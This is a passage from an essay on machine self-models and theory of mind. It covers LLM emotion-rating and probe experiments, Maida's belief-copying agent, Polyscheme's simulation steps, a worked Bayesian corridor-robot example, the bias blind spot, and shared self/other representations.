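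Within this range of sizes, larger models were no better at reporting the state before the question or at distinguishing the four states. The leading models of 2026 may differ. Martorell and Bianchi also used compressed versions of the models, one wording for each question, and no chain of thought. The probes may read the emotion a response expresses, which need not be a separate inner state. But a rating that fails to track the emotion expressed in the model's last response is a poor measure of any deeper state.

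None of this settles whether the models feel anything, and the researchers take no position on it. A model's denial doesn't settle it either. Nolte and colleagues quote ChatGPT saying that it has no self-awareness or personal experiences, but training could just as easily have produced the opposite claim, so the denial needs the same checks.

### Copying the self-model onto someone else

An agent that has a model of how it thinks can use that model to guess how others think. According to simulation theory, people do this by imagining themselves in the other person's position, with that person's beliefs and desires, and seeing what they would do. The main alternative is Gopnik's view that people apply a theory of how minds work. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) recommends simulation as the starting point for machines. When an agent meets another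 for the first time, it has no evidence about how the other thinks, so its own thinking is the best guide available.

*Introspection and Reasoning about the Beliefs of other Agents* (Maida, 1986) describes an early design for such copying, in which an agent keeps its beliefs as sentences in a database. The sentences about the agent itself form its self-model. When the agent reasons about its own beliefs, it can use only the self-model, even if the rest of the database contains more.

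The agent has three built-in abilities. It can reason by *modus ponens*, which means concluding *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". It can notice its own beliefs, so that if it believes *p*, it comes to believe that it believes *p*. And it can draw an analogy between itself and another agent. The self-model describes only the first two abilities.

Now the agent learns that someone called Pat has a structure like its own. In simplified form, it takes a sentence from its self-model and changes it in two steps:

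1. "I believe that *q* follows from *p* and 'if *p* then *q*'" becomes "Every agent believes that *q* follows from *p* and 'if *p* then *q*'".
2. The general statement then becomes "Pat believes that *q* follows from *p* and 'if *p* then *q*'".

The agent can now work out what Pat would conclude from Pat's beliefs. If Pat believes that Fido is ferocious, and that if Fido is ferocious he will bite, the agent will infer that Pat expects Fido to bite, without needing to observe Pat reasoning. But it generalises about every agent from a single case, itself.

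The agent models Pat as unable to draw analogies. The agent used this ability to build its model of Pat, but its self-model doesn't include it, and the agent can attribute to Pat only what it "realizes about itself", as Maida puts it. One result is that the agent doesn't expect Pat to model it in return. In a game where each had to guess the other's next move, the agent would treat Pat as a player who never considers what the agent is thinking.

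Maida also notes that the sentence about *modus ponens* describes the agent's reasoning without causing it. The agent reasons that way because of its wiring, and would still do so if someone deleted the sentence. If someone disabled the wiring but left the sentence, the agent would keep attributing the ability to every agent it met, even though it no longer had the ability itself.

Maida's designer writes the self-model by hand. Catriona Kennedy, who built the tamper-detecting system with two meta-levels, proposed in *Towards a Theory of Mind for Ethical Software Agents* (2012) that an agent could instead learn to simulate others from traces of its own processing. Her example is a broken vase. To fill in the details, suppose a household robot once knocked over a vase while reaching for a cup, because the cup hid the vase from its camera. If its trace records that it was reaching for the cup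 and had not detected the vase, the robot can learn that an agent may break something without meaning to. When it later sees a child break a vase, it can imagine the child in the same position and consider that this may have been an accident.

If the trace records only that the arm moved and the vase broke, the robot can't use its simulation to tell an accident from a deliberate act. It might then blame every child who breaks something, or none of them. An agent that has to judge people fairly needs traces that include what it was trying to do and what it failed to notice.

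Copying works only if the agent also allows for differences. Bello and Guarini sketch a way to do this in Polyscheme, a cognitive architecture that can reason about imaginary situations. To predict what another agent will do, the program goes through five steps:

1. It classifies the other as an agent.
2. It imagines a world in which the other agent and itself are the same.
3. It looks for known differences between the two.
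4. Wherever it finds one, it replaces the fact about itself with the fact about the other.
5. It reasons inside the imagined world and reads off a prediction.

The program carries over any of its own beliefs that it doesn't replace. In the imagined world, it downgrades these from certain to very likely, so that replacing one doesn't produce a contradiction. Introspection uses the same machinery, except that the program imagines a world in which it is itself. It finds no differences, so every belief keeps its full certainty.

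This could explain why people usually feel surer about their own minds than about other people's. But the program's certainty is high because there are no known differences between the self and itself, and it would be just as high if the self-model were wrong. The scheme is also only a sketch, and Bello and Guarini report no experiments testing its predictions.

### The errand that never happened

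A missing cause in the self-model can produce a false belief about another agent, and we can calculate the size of the effect. Suppose the corridor robot sees a second robot of the same design take the longer corridor, and tries to infer whether it has an errand there. The corridor robot knows that robots of this design have an errand in the longer corridor on 5 per cent of trips, and that they always take that corridor when they do.

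The answer depends on how often a robot would take the longer corridor without an errand, and the observer estimates that from its own case. By Bayes' theorem,

P(errand | long) = P(errand) / [P(errand) + P(no errand) × P(long | no errand)],

because a robot with an errand takes the longer corridor with probability 1. Suppose the observer built its self-model at a time when the shorter corridor was hardly ever wet. Its self-model says that it takes the shorter corridor, apart from unexplained detours on 1 per cent of trips. The probability of an errand is then 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or 0.84.

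But the shorter corridor is now wet on 10 per cent of trips, and every robot of this design avoids it when it is. With a self-model that includes this, the observer gets 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10), or 0.34. It is easier to see why if we count trips:

| Out of 1,000 trips by the second robot | Without wet floors in the self-model | With wet floors in the self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Long trips with an errand | 50 | 50 |
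| Long trips without an errand | 9.5 | 95 |
| All long trips | 59.5 | 145 |
| Share of long trips with an errand | 0.84 | 0.34 |

The first observer will usually think that the second robot is on an errand, even though the robot is more likely to be avoiding a puddle. This error comes entirely from a cause missing from the observer's model of itself, since the observer is right about how often errands occur and does the arithmetic correctly.

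The observers differ even more if they can see the floor. Suppose errands are equally common on wet and dry days. If the shorter corridor is wet, a robot will take the longer one with or without an errand, so the second observer learns nothing from the choice and goes back to a 5 per cent probability of an errand. If the floor is dry, the second observer can be sure there is an errand. The first observer stays at 84 per cent in both cases, because its self-model doesn't include wet floors.

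Updating on experience could make the first observer's mistake worse, although Cuzzolin makes continual updating the first principle of a machine theory of mind. The observer expects the second robot to take the longer corridor on about 6 per cent of trips, but will find that it does so on 14.5 per cent. If the observer still believes that unexplained detours are rare, it can account for the extra trips only by raising its estimate of how often the robot has an errand, from 5 to about 13.6 per cent of trips. When it next sees the robot in the longer corridor, it will put the probability of an errand at 0.94.

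Rabinowitz (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that people's understanding of one another is measured by how far their models let them predict and plan, not by how well the models match the real mechanism. By this standard, the revised observer would now be doing well, because it correctly predicts how often the second robot takes the longer corridor. However, it attributes errands to many trips that have none, and plans will sooner or later depend on those attributions. If it hands the second robot a parcel for someone in corridor B, expecting the robot to go there for an errand anyway, the parcel will go the wrong way on the next dry day. To correct itself, the observer needs evidence about errands or floors, not more evidence about the total number of long trips.

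### When the other is different, or only seems to be

A faithful self-model helps an agent understand others only to the extent that they resemble it. Suppose the second robot has rubber tyres and no wet-floor penalty. It takes the longer corridor only for errands, so the right answer is 1. The observer with the faithful self-model still answers 0.34, while the observer whose less faithful self-model leaves out wet floors gets closer, with 0.84.

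Polyscheme's replacement step could fix this if the observer knows about the difference. The observer would imagine itself with no wet-floor penalty and conclude that the other robot must have had an errand. But an observer whose self-model omits the penalty has nothing to replace, because it doesn't know that it has a penalty the other robot might lack. So a faithful self-model still has an advantage with an unfamiliar agent, because it lists the ways the other might differ.

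People are also prone to the opposite mistake of thinking they differ from others when they don't. Irene Scopelliti and others surveyed more than 600 Americans, and over 85 per cent said they were less biased than the average American. Only one person said they were more biased. The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues had named this the "bias blind spot" in 2002, meaning that people recognise how biases affect other people's judgements but miss how biases affect their own.

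Pronin and Matthew Kugler attribute the blind spot to a difference in the evidence people use to judge themselves and others. People judge whether someone else is biased by her behavior, but they look for bias in themselves by searching their thoughts and feelings for a biased motive. Since biases mostly work without producing any such thought, people usually find none and mistake this for evidence that they are unbiased.

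Pronin and Kugler tested the idea by recording people as they thought aloud about whether bias had affected an answer they had given. The speakers persuaded themselves that it probably hadn't, but other people who heard the recordings weren't convinced. So the two groups differed in how much they trusted introspection, even though both had access to roughly the same thoughts.

An agent can make this error even when its general theory is correct. In one of their experiments, people rated themselves above others on desirable qualities, and the researchers then explained how bias can affect such ratings. The participants still thought they were less susceptible to it than the others in the study. The corridor robot would make the same error if it learned from watching other robots that its design avoids wet floors, then searched its own log, found no mention of a wet floor, and concluded that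 it was an exception. To avoid this, it would have to judge itself as it judges the others, by which way it goes when the floor is wet.

### Learning about oneself from others

So far the agent has started with a model of itself and extended it to others. Dix (2017), in *I in an other's eye*, argues that the order is reversed in people, who first learned to understand others and came to know their own minds through that, as an accident of social life.

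Dix's first reason is that self-knowledge is hard, though the usual view assumes it is easy. Experts, for instance, struggle to describe how they do what they do, even when someone tries to draw it out of them. He also doubts that people need to look within themselves to understand each other, and cites Wittgenstein's question of whether you do this to recognise the fury in someone's face.

Dix argues mainly from evolution. A complex ability has to develop through small steps, each of which was useful at the time. A sense of self may help people to build languages and cultures, but those benefits came too late to explain how it began. Understanding others would have been useful much earlier. To predict what another creature will do, it often helps to know what it expects from you. If you want to know whether it will run away, you have to consider whether it thinks you are about to attack.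 You then have a model of yourself, seen from the outside, as a creature with intentions. Dix suggests that people came to apply this outside view to themselves, so that the self as others see it ("me") came before the self as subject ("I").

Some writers on child development agree. According to *Inside Loops* (2007), young children's understanding of minds is almost entirely about other people, and they are generally unaware of how their own minds work. The evidence is indirect. Young children follow other people's gaze and imitate them, but don't yet show introspection or memories of their own past as such. A child could, however, follow her mother's gaze without attributing any beliefs to her. Nichols's evidence that children can say what they know before they can say what others know also counts against this view. Dix claims only that self-knowledge and the understanding of others develop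 at least together in early childhood.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* makes a similar argument about machines. It suggests that intelligent agents, including language models, may come to model themselves because they need to model others who are modelling them. The argument is theoretical, but a language model that has learned from people's writing could well apply a theory of human minds to itself. Its description of its feelings would then be wrong wherever it differs from a person, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers was.

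An agent could also correct its self-model by observing others. The corridor robot can't find wet floors in its log, but it could see them while watching a second robot of the same design. After a few days it would notice that the other robot takes the longer corridor whenever the shorter one is wet. If it then infers that it probably does the same, it will have found a cause that it couldn't have found by studying its own trace. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers might likewise have learned more about why they chose their stockings by watching fifty strangers choose than by searching their memories.

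A self-model learned this way can be faithful, but it isn't grounded. If the robot's own wet-floor penalty changed, the robot would find out only by watching itself, as it watches others.

### One representation for both?

An agent could also use the same internal representation for its own states and for other agents' states, so neither self-knowledge nor knowledge of others would have to come first. *Leveraging First Person Experience* describes an artificial agent that could be built this way. The agent has to work out where some treats are and which box its opponent will choose. One set of modules handles what the agent sees, believes and decides, and a mirrored set does the same for its opponent. The designer can make each module share its parameters with its counterpart.

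With shared parameters, whatever the agent learns about how its own seeing leads to believing immediately applies to its opponent. This should save a lot of learning if the two are alike. But a mistake in one module affects both sides, and the agent can't represent its opponent as processing what it sees differently from the agent itself. It can only give the two sides different inputs.

Nobody designed how language models represent their own mental states and those of others, so researchers have to find out what training produced. There is some evidence that the two share representations. Martorell and Bianchi report that Sofroniew and others found in 2026 that probes for emotions in a model's activations respond to the emotions of any character in the text, not only to the model's own. A reading of "sad" could therefore mean that the model is in a state like sadness, or that it is processing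 a story about a sad person.

At each turn of their experiment, Martorell and Bianchi also asked the models to rate the user's state and, separately, the assistant's state in the third person. If the models' self-ratings were really about themselves, they should have agreed closely with the ratings of the assistant and much less with those of the user. But the associations were 0.31 to 0.44 with the assistant ratings and 0.27 to 0.38 with the user ratings. For focus, the self-rating was closer to the user rating.

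Larger models separated themselves from the user somewhat better, which was one of the few respects in which size helped. The gap between the two associations grew by 0.08 with each doubling of size among the Llama models and by 0.05 among the Gemma models.

The result is compatible with a shared representation but doesn't establish one. Two people in a friendly conversation are often both cheerful, so accurate ratings of each would also rise and fall together. The models might also have judged the mood of the whole conversation and given both parties similar ratings. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to make the two states differ. For example, they could push a model's activations towards sadness while the user's messages stay cheerful, and see whether its rating of the user falls along with its rating of itself.
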